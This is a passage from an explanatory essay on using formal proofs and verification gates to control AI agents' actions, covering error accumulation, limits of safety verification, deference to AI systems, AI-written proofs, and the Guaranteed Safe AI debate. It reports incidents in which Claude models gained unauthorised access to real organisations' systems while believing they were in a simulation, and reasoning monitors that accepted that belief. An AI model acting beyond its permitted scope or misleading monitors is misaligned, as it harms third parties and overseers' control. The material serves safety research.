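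Under the assumptions of the theorem about this design, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous behind its gate. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so it doesn't bound the error in the predictor's estimate for a single complaint.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a gate has a 0.1% chance of accepting each unsafe proposal, and the errors are independent. After 10,000 unsafe proposals, it will have accepted ten on average, and the chance that it has accepted none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0045%.

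The chance that the parent never accepts an unsafe proposal depends on how many proposals are unsafe. If a well-meaning child makes 10,000 proposals and only 100 are unsafe, the parent has about a 90% chance of rejecting all 100. A hostile child can make every proposal unsafe and try again after each refusal, so the parent should limit the number of attempts.

Known risks add up too across the actions that the gate approves. Bengio and colleagues point out that if each of 25 actions carries a 10% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 93%. The parent therefore needs to limit the total risk as well as the risk of each action.

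In an interactive proof, running more rounds solves the problem with little extra work. The chance of accepting even one of 10,000 false claims is at most about 1% after 20 rounds of the graph test, and about one in a hundred million after 40, because the parent tosses new coins in each round. Asking an AI judge the same question again gives much less protection, since an argument that fooled it once will probably fool it again. Carro and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy when they combined several AI judges, although weighted voting did help human judges.

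### Whether a gate can keep accepting

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can approve changes to an AI system forever while keeping the total risk bounded. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth change if it is unsafe, and let aₙ be the chance that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

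- The sum of all the δₙ is finite, which keeps the total risk bounded.
- The sum of all the aₙ is infinite, so the gate never stops accepting improvements.

A constant error of 0.1% fails the first condition. An error of 0.001/n² on the nth change meets it, because the errors sum to about 0.0016, but the gate has to become stricter with every change.

This strictness also affects safe changes when the gate classifies changes by their measured features. If safe and unsafe changes have overlapping features, then aₙ ≤ C × δₙᵝ, where C and β are constants and β is less than 1. Scrivens proves that the sum of the aₙ is finite whenever δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p greater than 1, provided the overlap is large enough. For example, if δₙ shrinks as 1/n² and β is 3/4, then aₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/n¹·⁵. Some slower schedules escape this result, but the gate still accepts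 few safe changes. In Scrivens's example, with a million changes and a total risk of 1, it would accept at most about 87 safe changes, compared with about 500,000 for a sound verifier.

The impossibility result is about infinite sums, so it doesn't apply to a single action. Only the inequality still applies, and it describes a trade-off between rejecting unsafe actions and accepting safe ones. Suppose the gate gives each action a score, and the scores of safe and unsafe actions follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart. A gate that accepts 0.1% of unsafe actions can accept only about 1.8% of safe ones. If the curves are five standard deviations apart, it can accept about 97%.

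Scrivens's theorem is about continuous changes to a system's parameters, but the same mathematics applies to a classifier that judges a long series of single actions, such as emails or payments, if the features of safe and unsafe actions overlap in the required way. They don't always overlap. A request to read a public train timetable may have features that no unsafe action has, in which case a gate can accept it every time without risk. Scrivens also shows that the result doesn't apply to a sound verifier, since its δₙ is always zero.

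An interactive proof also avoids it, even though its error is never zero. If the parent uses at least 10 + 2 log₂ n rounds of the graph test on the nth claim, the chance of accepting that claim when it is false is at most 1/(1,024n²). The chance of ever accepting a false claim, over an endless series of them, is then less than 0.2%. An honest child still passes every time, and the ten-thousandth claim needs only 37 rounds. The classifier can't lower its error this way because it has to decide from a fixed set of features, whereas the parent in an interactive proof can always ask for more evidence.

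### Whether checking is easier than generating

Checking a factorisation is much easier than finding it. Paul Christiano argued in 2022 that checking is also easier in almost every area of research and development. People can recognise a good design or a working experiment that they couldn't have come up with.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that checking something is not always easier than making it. It is easy to write a program that runs forever, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will. Ordinary products can also be hard to check. A buyer who doesn't know what can go wrong with a product won't know what to look for, and a dishonest seller can put the fault where the buyer is least likely to look.

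Some respondents reply that a sensible parent would allow for the child being dishonest, choose tasks that are easy to check, and act only when the expected benefit is positive. Suppose an action has a 99% chance of gaining 100 euros and a 1% chance of losing 5,000 euros. On average it gains 49 euros, so it may be worth accepting. If the possible loss is a million euros, the action loses 9,901 euros on average. The reply works for modest stakes, but for very large ones the parent still needs a check that almost never fails.

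Wentworth's example is correct, but a gate can refuse any program that comes without a proof. The value of this approach depends on how much useful work can come with evidence that the parent can check. A great deal of work on payments and compilers can, but nobody knows whether the same is true of a plan to deal with a hostile rival or a new theory of how to make AI safe.

The experimental evidence is also inconclusive. Elasky and colleagues measured how much better each critic was at judging solutions than at producing them, but this gap didn't predict whether debate would help. That depended instead on whether the critic was better than the judge at judging solutions. They also cite earlier work which found that larger models are better critics, but that their answers are harder to criticise. A parent that relies on AI critics therefore depends on the critics keeping up with the child,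 and on being able to tell when the critics are right.

### When the parent has to defer

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that it will become increasingly hard to avoid leaving decisions to AI systems, because checking everything will be too slow to compete and, beyond some level of capability, untrustworthy systems will be impossible to control. In full deference, AI systems would do nearly all the work of developing their successors, managing risks and choosing strategies.

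Single checks are weakest for these tasks. Suppose an AI system recommends spending the next three months on one approach to safety research instead of another. Each step may look harmless, the results may not be clear for years, and the reviewers may understand the subject less well than the system does. Redwood Research concludes that the system must not be secretly working against its overseers, and that it must be wise and well-meaning enough to do good work that nobody can check. Much like a system certificate, this is a claim about the system as a whole, but the evidence would come from tests and training methods instead of a proof.

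The obvious weakness of this evidence is that a system that behaves well on tasks people can check may behave differently on tasks they can't. The post mostly assumes that someone has separately ruled out deliberate deception and other causes of misleading tests. The hope is that the first systems people trust will help make their successors more trustworthy, and the post recommends starting with systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. It also says that deferring in a rush would be extremely risky and that more time would be much better.

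The pressure to defer comes partly from competition, so an agreement to slow down could reduce it. Deference can also be partial. Redwood Research describes trusting AI systems fully on some tasks while keeping others under control. The family could let the travel agent decide which city its children would enjoy most, a judgement that no gate can check, and still require a proof for every payment and use of the passport.

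## Whether the child can supply the proofs

If every payment needs a proof and the travel agent can't find any, the family's money is safe but they can't take their trip. Until recently, this would have been the likely result because formal proofs took experts years to write.

The usual example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers proved that its code meets its specification. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 435 lines of C per person-year.

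### Proofs about existing software

Programmers often look for bugs with fuzz tests, which run code on huge numbers of generated inputs and report any crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude started from existing fuzz tests and proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 test programs that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The work took a few weeks, and the proofs were checked by Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean.

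The proofs assume a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget on a RISC-V processor, and they rely on a model of how Linux behaves. They cover only the parts of each library that the test programs call. Claude also patched bugs, so some of the proofs are about repaired code. It found no proof for some other targets, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications.

Comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years exaggerates the change, because a program that returns the wrong answer without crashing would pass Anthropic's test but not seL4's. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports a fairer comparison, in which Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker rejects programs that might use the same data in conflicting ways. The 39,000-line proof took 27 working days with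 Claude's help, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. That is four or five times faster, though nobody repeated the work without AI to test the estimate. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but Sergey had to come up with the new proof strategies. One of these, for reasoning about function calls, took two days.

Later projects have left more of the proving to AI. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs about the unmodified code behind the messaging app Signal. A human-guided agent wrote the specifications, and a team of prover agents then autonomously wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which people have to trust. They don't have to trust the proofs, because Lean checks them.

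### Proofs that the recipient could not have written

Last summer Dmitriy Traytel, a computer scientist who works on proof software, asked Claude to formalise a recent theorem in financial mathematics. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) says he is "quite clueless" about the field. In his prompts, he mostly asked Claude to formalise the article and then encouraged it to keep going. Three weeks later he had a proof of more than 100,000 lines that the proof checker Isabelle accepted, so he could be confident that the theorem followed from its definitions, although he could not have written the proof himself. However, the theorem's statement is complex, and Isabelle can't check whether it matches the one in the article.

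Anyone can read the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and mathematicians had been collaborating since 2024 to put it into Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude finished the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to read it all. Lean checked the proof instead, and another program confirmed that the theorem matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

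Wiles had already supplied the argument, so this project tested whether an AI system could write an enormous formal proof, not whether it could discover the idea behind one. A child that has to justify a hotel booking mostly needs to be able to write formal proofs.

### What the benchmarks measure

Proving a given statement is a different skill from writing it. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark that covers the same classical algorithms in three verification languages, separates a verified program into its specification, its code and its proof. Models may also have to find an invariant for each loop. In one search problem, the invariant is that every element before the current position is smaller than the target. A wrong invariant does no harm because the proof fails, but if the specification is wrong, the proof may succeed and establish a property nobody wanted.

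*AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests*, a position paper from Stanford, charts models from OpenAI's o1 to Claude Opus 4.7, up to April 2026. It shows gaps of 75–95% between passing tests and proving correctness, so on those tasks, models that usually wrote code that passed the tests could seldom prove it correct. This is the most discouraging evidence about whether a child could satisfy a gate, but it is already out of date. Traytel used the later models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and the model that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem was roughly comparable to Fable 5.1. However, the people running those projects could keep retrying for days or weeks, and people tend to publish the projects that worked.

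Many benchmark tasks are also simpler than real software. *P³* (2026) points out that most tasks in earlier Lean benchmarks come from textbooks and programming contests and concern a single function with one or two invariants. It introduces Lean4Commit0, whose tasks come from 108 open-source libraries and involve several operations that share the same data. An agent's actions are more like these operations, since booking a room, cancelling one and paying a fee all change the same total.

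Writing the statement seems harder to automate than proving it. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) gives models 400 problems in four programming languages and scores both whether the specification covers the request and whether the verifier accepts the program. It finds that poor specifications remain a bottleneck. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, reach a similar view from practice. They discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a software library from a couple of short prompts and got 16 sets of bug fixes. They accept that the bugs were real, but argue that a run like this doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells help with specifications and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the benchmark supports it.

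*AutoSpec* (2026) warns that a language model may change a program's meaning when translating it into a verification language, so a proof about the translation may not apply to the original. It uses a mechanical translator from Rust to Lean instead.

These problems matter less for a gate like that of Ciliberto and colleagues, which works out each obligation itself. People still need to write the contract and the action models well, but they can do that before the child starts work and take as long as they need.

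### Finding a proof in time

A travel agent can't spend three weeks on each booking. We can't tell how quickly a model can prove one small statement from the totals for the long projects. In the Fermat project, Claude finished an intermediate theorem every 32 seconds on average, but many agents were working at once, and some theorems must have taken far longer than others.

Obligations about budgets and addresses should be much easier. In Ciliberto and colleagues' illustration of the travel contract, each proof is a single line that leaves most of the work to Lean's automation. One is just the command "decide", which makes Lean settle a condition by calculation. However, the proofs are schematic, and nobody timed an agent writing them.

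*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and make the model try again. This is right about safety, but each failed attempt takes time. In the earlier example of cloud computing jobs, the child had 40 minutes before its purchase would no longer fit the budget. If each attempt at the proof takes ten minutes and independently has a 60% chance of success, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%. For a task with 20 such actions, the chance of finding every proof in time is only about 60%.

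Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that fails to satisfy an obligation once will probably fail again, so the true figure could be lower or higher. Running the four attempts at the same time would also make the obligation easier to satisfy, because the child would need to allow for only ten minutes of rising costs instead of 40.

A missed proof doesn't always end the task either, since the child can propose something easier to justify.

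### Making proofs cheaper

The simplest saving is to prove something once and reuse it. For hotels that may add a fee of up to 5%, the following lemma covers every booking:

for all t, q and B, if t + 1.05q ≤ B, then a booking at price q keeps a total of t within the budget B.

For the earlier booking at 1,000 euros, the child then only has to show that 900 + 1,050 ≤ 2,000. If the lemma takes ten minutes to prove and each use takes two seconds, 100 bookings need about 13 minutes of proving. Without the lemma, they could need almost 17 hours.

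Lemmas save work only if the prover can find them again. Anthropic explains that the system in the Fermat project kept a plain-language description of every theorem so that agents could search for results they already had. For contracts, Ciliberto and colleagues similarly propose reviewed templates for common requirements, and modules that package tools with their action models and guarantees. A payment module could then serve many contracts with different budgets.

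The child also doesn't have to write the proofs itself. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a way to verify cryptographic code in which one set of tools translates the code into Lean, shared libraries provide the mathematical definitions, and two specialised AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, find the proofs. A travel agent could likewise pass its obligations to a prover that knows nothing about travel. The parent wouldn't need to trust the prover, but privacy might be a concern. An obligation contains what the child can see, such as the family's bookings and spending, so sending it to another company discloses that information. The prover should run inside the same sandbox as the child, unless the contract permits the disclosure.

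Precise feedback makes provers better as well as safer. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* explains that a proof assistant's responses let an AI system work towards a correct solution without a person judging each attempt. An evaluation by the company, which builds verification tools, suggests that verified programming is catching up with ordinary programming in the length of task AI can handle.

The cost of proofs varies widely. Traytel used an ordinary subscription and ran into its limits, so Claude Fable 5 drafted as much as it could and a cheaper setup with Claude Opus 5 continued from its notes. The Fermat proof took about six billion output tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces), or about 200,000 per intermediate theorem. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that would be $60,000 in total, or $2 per theorem. Two dollars is negligible for a hotel booking, but it would be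 too much for an agent that makes thousands of small purchases.

Experts still take part in much of this work. Galois, a formal methods company, found in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that an early version of Claude Code could complete many complex steps but needed a human "project manager". In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) describes a proof about everything a Linux process does while it runs one program. The team behind that proof also combined AI models with expert guidance. An expert may not be available when a gate has to check an action at three in the morning.

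### How to test an agent behind a gate

A trial should give the same agent the same tasks with and without the gate, and count how many it completes each time. It should also include a third version in which the gate applies simple rules and needs no proofs. If the agent completes as many tasks under the simple rules as it does when it must supply proofs, with no more violations, the proofs aren't worth requiring.

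Refusals need more care, because a refusal may be correct. Suppose the child proposes 1,000 actions and the gate refuses 100. For each refusal, the researchers can give a prover plenty of time to prove either the obligation or its negation. If it proves that 70 of the obligations are false and 20 are true, the child missed at least 20 proofs that it could have found. The other ten remain undecided. Some of the 70 actions may have been harmless in practice, and the researchers would have to simulate the actual outcomes to find out how many.

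Counting violations is useful mainly for testing the assumptions behind the guarantee, such as the accuracy of the action models. A trial without violations is weak evidence by itself. If 1,000 independent actions produce none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. Researchers should therefore include an agent that tries to cause violations, as Zhou and colleagues did with their energy systems.

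Researchers should include failed attempts when they measure the time and money each proof takes. If an attempt costs 50 cents and one in four succeeds, each proof costs 2 euros on average, and a trip with 20 actions costs 40 euros in proofs. Researchers should also vary the deadline, since an agent that finds 95% of its proofs within an hour may find only half of them within a minute.

Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how many tasks an agent completes when it must prove each tool call, or how many safe actions it fails to justify. Their theorem covers violations, under its assumptions, but it can't predict either of these numbers. The closest measurements come from different systems. Amit and colleagues measured how often a small model could prove its answers, but only for one kind of problem. Palumbo and colleagues measured completed tasks, refusals and running time for a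 gate that computes its own verdicts. Checking a small proof can take only milliseconds, so the main unknown is how long an agent would take to find one.

The 97 AgentDojo tasks that Palumbo and colleagues used would be a reasonable start. Someone would have to write a contract and action models for banking, travel and office work, then run a current model on the tasks with and without requiring proofs.

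## From a valid proof to a safe outcome

Even if the travel agent finds a proof for every action and a sound checker accepts them all, the family could still overspend, arrive to find no room, or pay for a trip that nobody can take. Each proof is only about the contract's record of the world and a model of how an action changes that record. Ciliberto and colleagues give three conditions that connect such proofs to what actually happens.

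Let w stand for the real situation, including what the hotels have charged and which rooms they are holding, and let s be the state that the contract records. Write ρ(w, s) for "s is a valid description of w". A description can be cautious. If the recorded total is an upper limit, 1,500 euros is a valid description of any real spending up to that amount. Safe(w) means that the real situation has the protection the parties wanted. The conditions are:

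- Coverage: the action model includes every recorded state that the action can lead to, even briefly.
- Fidelity: if the recorded state describes the real situation when an action begins, it continues to do so throughout the action.
- Adequacy: if ρ(w, s) and C(s) both hold, then Safe(w) holds.

The theorem that the recorded state always satisfies the constraint C already assumes coverage. By fidelity, that state also describes the real situation, so by adequacy the real situation is safe.

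### How each condition can fail

Suppose the family has committed 900 euros and the child proposes a room at 600. According to the action model, the total will be either 900 or 1,500 euros, so the proof is easy. But if the hotel's server is slow to answer, the booking tool tries again and sometimes books two rooms. The recorded total then rises to 2,100 euros, a state missing from the model, so coverage fails. One remedy is to give each request an identifier and reuse it for every retry, so that the hotel treats the second request as a copy of the first. Ciliberto and colleagues do this for payments.

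Fidelity fails if the hotel cancels a room and the record still lists it as held. The travel agency's agent could then prove that the family has all three nights and collect its 300 euros. Authenticating the confirmation wouldn't help, because the hotel did send it.

If the parties decide that the record means only "the hotel confirmed this room", it stays true after a cancellation but doesn't show that the family has somewhere to sleep. It is better for the hotel to promise to hold the room until a stated time, say 18:00, and for the record to cover only the period up to then. The gate must then make sure that the payment starts before 18:00. If it last read the clock at 17:50 and up to 15 minutes may pass before the payment starts, it has to allow for a start at 18:05 and refuse the payment.

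Adequacy can fail even when the model and the record are perfect. The contract that requires a flight and a hotel doesn't require them to match, so the child can satisfy every clause and still produce a useless trip by booking three nights from 9 May and a flight that lands on 12 May, the morning the family would have to check out. The family could add a clause about dates and cities, but the contract would still allow a flight that lands at midnight, two hours after the hotel's reception closes.

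Once somebody has defined Safe, a proof can show that the clauses guarantee it, but not that the definition captures what the family wants. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using an AI system to draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language, and search for outcomes that satisfy every clause but look wrong. A family that saw the 12 May flight would spot the problem at once. Using AI this way seems sensible, but nobody has yet tested it for these contracts, and the search can miss problems.

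A single event outside the gate can also break the argument in different ways. Suppose someone uses the family's card to spend 1,500 euros directly. If the record doesn't change, fidelity fails. If the record changes in a way the action model didn't allow, coverage fails. If the model allows such a payment at any moment, the gate can't approve any booking, because the family might go over budget while the booking is being made.

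### A false description of the environment

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes what can happen when AI models receive a false description of their surroundings. The models were taking cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Their instructions described a fictional scenario without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the real internet. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

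Nobody was using action proofs in these incidents, so they are only an illustration. But suppose a gate had required every action to affect only simulated machines, and its record had wrongly listed the whole network as simulated. The child could have proved that each action met the requirement, and the actions would still have reached real companies.

The record in this example is wrong from the start. Ciliberto and colleagues' full fidelity condition covers this case because it also requires that a contract become active only when its state describes the world. A gate for an offline test could try to reach several outside addresses and block the test if any responded. This would probably have revealed an open connection, though it wouldn't prove that the network was closed.

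The parent can't count on the child to notice the mistake. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic first thought the models in three of the incidents had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief, despite considerable evidence against it. In reruns of the most serious incident with altered evidence, Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

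Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. A gate should therefore get its facts about the environment from measurements that the child can't influence, not from the child's account.

An accurate description of the network might not have been enough. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The instructions hadn't stated which systems the models were allowed to attack. That missing rule is closer to a failure of adequacy.

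Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these incidents from one at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

A network connection is easy to test, but many safety claims depend on parts of the world that are harder to describe. Tegmark and Omohundro were optimistic about such claims, and imagined drones and DNA synthesis machines that wouldn't operate without a proof of safety.

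Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader framework with three parts:

- A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides evidence that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

For everything a system may do, the world model must include every future effect that matters to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide this assurance, because testers may miss a serious failure and conditions may change after the tests. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports building good models, but it doesn't show that we need formal proofs,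 since engineers also relied on measurements and safety margins.

Critics object that a proof is always about a model, and that models of the physical world are rough. They cite the Perseverance Mars mission, where engineers formally verified that landing software would run as designed, but not that the spacecraft would land safely or that no transistor would fail. Critics also doubt that anyone could collect enough data about the starting conditions, or that a guarantee could last long.

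*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, a model may correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. A model also doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions if it allows for every possibility. A monitor can compare the predictions with what happens and switch to a more cautious system if they differ.

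This answer is right in principle, and the hotel fee of up to 5% worked the same way. But as with the shield for wet roads, a more cautious model makes the gate refuse more harmless actions. A monitor helps only if there is still time to act when it detects the problem, for example by turning off a heater. It can't recall an organism that has escaped.

The two sides also disagree about how much the framework promises. Critics say that its supporters want to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, who now works on a British programme in this field, replied that a specification may instead allow a certain probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues do accept probability bounds, but these bounds still depend on the model. Suppose a proof shows that the risk is at most one in a million if the model is right, and there is a 2% chance that the model is wrong in some important way. All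 we can conclude is that

P(harm) ≤ 0.98 × 0.000001 + 0.02 ≈ 0.02.

A stronger proof would hardly change this figure. To lower it, we would need better evidence for the model.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. But drug regulators rely mainly on trials, so the comparison is a better argument for measuring risks than for requiring formal proofs.

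How much a proof can establish depends on the action, as the next three cases show.

### A payment

Ciliberto and colleagues work out how a gate could keep real charges within a budget B. The gate sends the payment provider instructions, each with a spending limit, and keeps its own ledger. For each instruction j, let rⱼ be the limit in the ledger, uⱼ the limit that the provider has issued, and aⱼ the amount that merchants have charged. The argument is short:

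1. Only the gate can issue instructions. It records each limit first, and never removes or lowers an entry. Therefore uⱼ ≤ rⱼ.
2. The provider never lets the charges, including fees, exceed the limit. Therefore aⱼ ≤ uⱼ.
3. Adding up all the instructions, the total charged is at most the total in the ledger.
4. The gate has kept the total in the ledger at or below B, so the total charged is also at most B.

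The order in line 1 matters because if the gate updated the ledger only when a receipt arrived, the child could get a second payment approved before the first one appeared there. Line 2 depends on the provider's rules. If merchants may exceed a limit of 900 euros by 5%, the gate must record 945 euros.

The critics are right that no proof about the gate can make the provider respect its limits. But assuming that it will is a simple assumption about software that the provider controls, and the parties can compare the provider's statements with the ledger without needing a model of the economy or of anyone's psychology. If nobody can issue new instructions after the contract ends, the protection continues, because the ledger already covers any late charges. For payments, then, the supporters have the better argument, although the proof doesn't show that the family is getting value for its money.

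### A software change

Suppose the child proposes a faster version of the booking program and proves that it gives the same output as the old one for every input. A program already consists of exact instructions, so the model can be very accurate.

The two sides come closest to agreeing on cases like this. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who criticises the wider programme of proofs in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, broadly favours using AI to develop formally verified software, though not as a substitute for other AI safety work. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, points to HACMS, a US military research programme whose verified components withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a manned helicopter.

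Problems are more likely where the program interacts with the outside world. If a hotel starts quoting prices in pounds but the program assumes euros, the old and new versions will both record 900 pounds as 900 euros. The proof that they behave identically is still valid, but the family's total is wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues note that specifications and interactions with outside components are known sources of failure even in verified systems.

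### A biological experiment

Suppose a laboratory's agent proposes to grow a modified bacterium in a sealed tank. The agent might prove that the control software never opens the drain until a sensor has shown a sterilising temperature for 30 minutes. This proof is about the software and assumes that the sensor works.

It is much harder to prove that the bacterium would be harmless if it escaped, because that depends on what it would do in soil, animals and human bodies. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds says proofs about biology would need something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". AI may shorten that considerably, but it would have to improve our knowledge of biology as well as our ability to find proofs.

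Supporters don't need an exact simulation if they can find a model that allows for everything the bacterium might do. The simplest such model treats every organism as potentially lethal unless there is strong evidence that it is harmless. If only 20 of 1,000 proposed organisms have such evidence, the gate will approve at most 20 and will probably refuse the new organisms that researchers most want to study. The evidence for those 20 would come from experience and experiments, not from a proof.

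The laboratory would do better to prove that the bacterium stays in the tank. That proof would depend mostly on engineering instead of biology, though it would still rely on seals, sensors and the people who maintain them. For now, the critics are right about proofs of biological harmlessness. A gate can enforce the laboratory's precautions, but biologists still have to judge whether those precautions are enough.

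### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas will probably come from Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple and will end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could operate in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

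The plan has changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that the programme had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for this work because general AI models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for the team to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

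The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it is providing £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. It has cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the existing ones will run to completion.

ARIA's stated reasons for the change were the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, so it doesn't show that proofs about physical systems have failed. But the programme will now provide less evidence about the disputed cases than ARIA first intended. For scientific models of epidemics and the climate, for example, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. That is a significant concession, because a consistent model of an epidemic can still make false predictions.

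### Harms that the contract doesn't mention

A gate protects only what its clauses cover. Suppose the child reserves a refundable room at each of ten hotels and cancels nine on the last day. The family's contract may allow this if refundable reservations don't count towards the budget, even though the hotels lose business and other travellers can't find rooms.

Some contracts harm outsiders because the parties keep to them. For example, two shops could bind their pricing agents never to sell a product for less than 100 euros. Without a gate, each shop would be tempted to undercut the other, which would benefit customers, but a gate lets each shop rely on the other to keep its prices high. Ciliberto and colleagues recognise that credible commitments can support harmful coordination and make threats more convincing. They suggest that certain contracts could require outside approval or disclosure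 before anyone may run them.

The parties have little reason to write clauses that protect outsiders, so someone else has to set minimum requirements. Dalrymple and colleagues say that safety specifications should reflect society's view of acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. A legislature could, for example, forbid any contract that fixes prices. A proof can't determine what such a rule should be, but once lawmakers have stated it precisely, a gate can enforce it as easily as it enforces a budget.

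### Flaws in the checker and its host

The three conditions assume that the checker is sound and that the gate follows its procedure. A mistake in the checker could affect every action that relies on it, while a mistake in the model of one hotel's booking tool affects only bookings at that hotel.

The gate's host computer also has to protect the contract, the recorded state and the link between each proof and its action. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore have both parties use remote attestation before they sign, which provides evidence of exactly which software the host is running, so the parties don't have to rely on the operator's word. They still have to trust the hardware that produces this evidence, and attestation can't reveal a bug in software that both parties have approved.

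A host can also cause harm by stopping. In the earlier example of cloud computing jobs, the gate kept 20 euros in reserve for a ten-minute shutdown at 2 euros a minute. If the host freezes for three hours, the bill rises by 360 euros before the gate can react. One solution is a lease, a permission that expires unless the gate renews it. With a ten-minute lease, the jobs would run for at most ten minutes after the last renewal and then take up to ten more minutes to shut down. The gate would need 40 euros in reserve instead of 20, but a long freeze could no longer push spending over the budget.

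The privacy problem with outside provers also applies to the child. If it runs on another company's servers, the family must either let that company receive everything the child sees or require the child to run somewhere more private.

### Who answers for each assumption

With so many assumptions, the parties need a record of what supports each one. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has some property, with evidence for each condition the argument relies on. Ciliberto and colleagues arrange theirs as a tree, with the main claim at the top and more specific conditions below it. Each branch ends at something a person or organisation can take responsibility for.

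They distinguish four ways of dealing with a condition. The parties can prove it, make someone responsible for it, reduce the risk that it fails, or accept that risk. For the family's trip, part of the assurance case might look like this:

| Assumption | Who answers for it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The gate records each payment before issuing it | Developer of the payment software | Proof about the code |
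| Charges never exceed an instruction's limit | Payment provider | Written commitment and regular checks of its statements |
| The hotel holds each confirmed room until the stated time | Hotel | Written commitment |
| The child can act only through the gate | Operator of the gate | Inspection and attempts to break out |
| The clauses capture what the family wants | Family and travel agency | Review of sample trips; both accept the remaining risk |

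If each of these five assumptions has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 5%. If the payment provider changes its rules about who may issue instructions, the parties can also use the table to see which arguments they need to check again.

The parties need evidence that an assumption is true, as well as the name of someone responsible for it, because a provider may promise to refund any overcharge without showing that its software prevents overcharges. They should also agree in advance what happens if the assumption turns out to be false. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest deposits, insurance or automatic refunds from money held in reserve. An automatic refund is also an action, so it needs the same analysis as any other.

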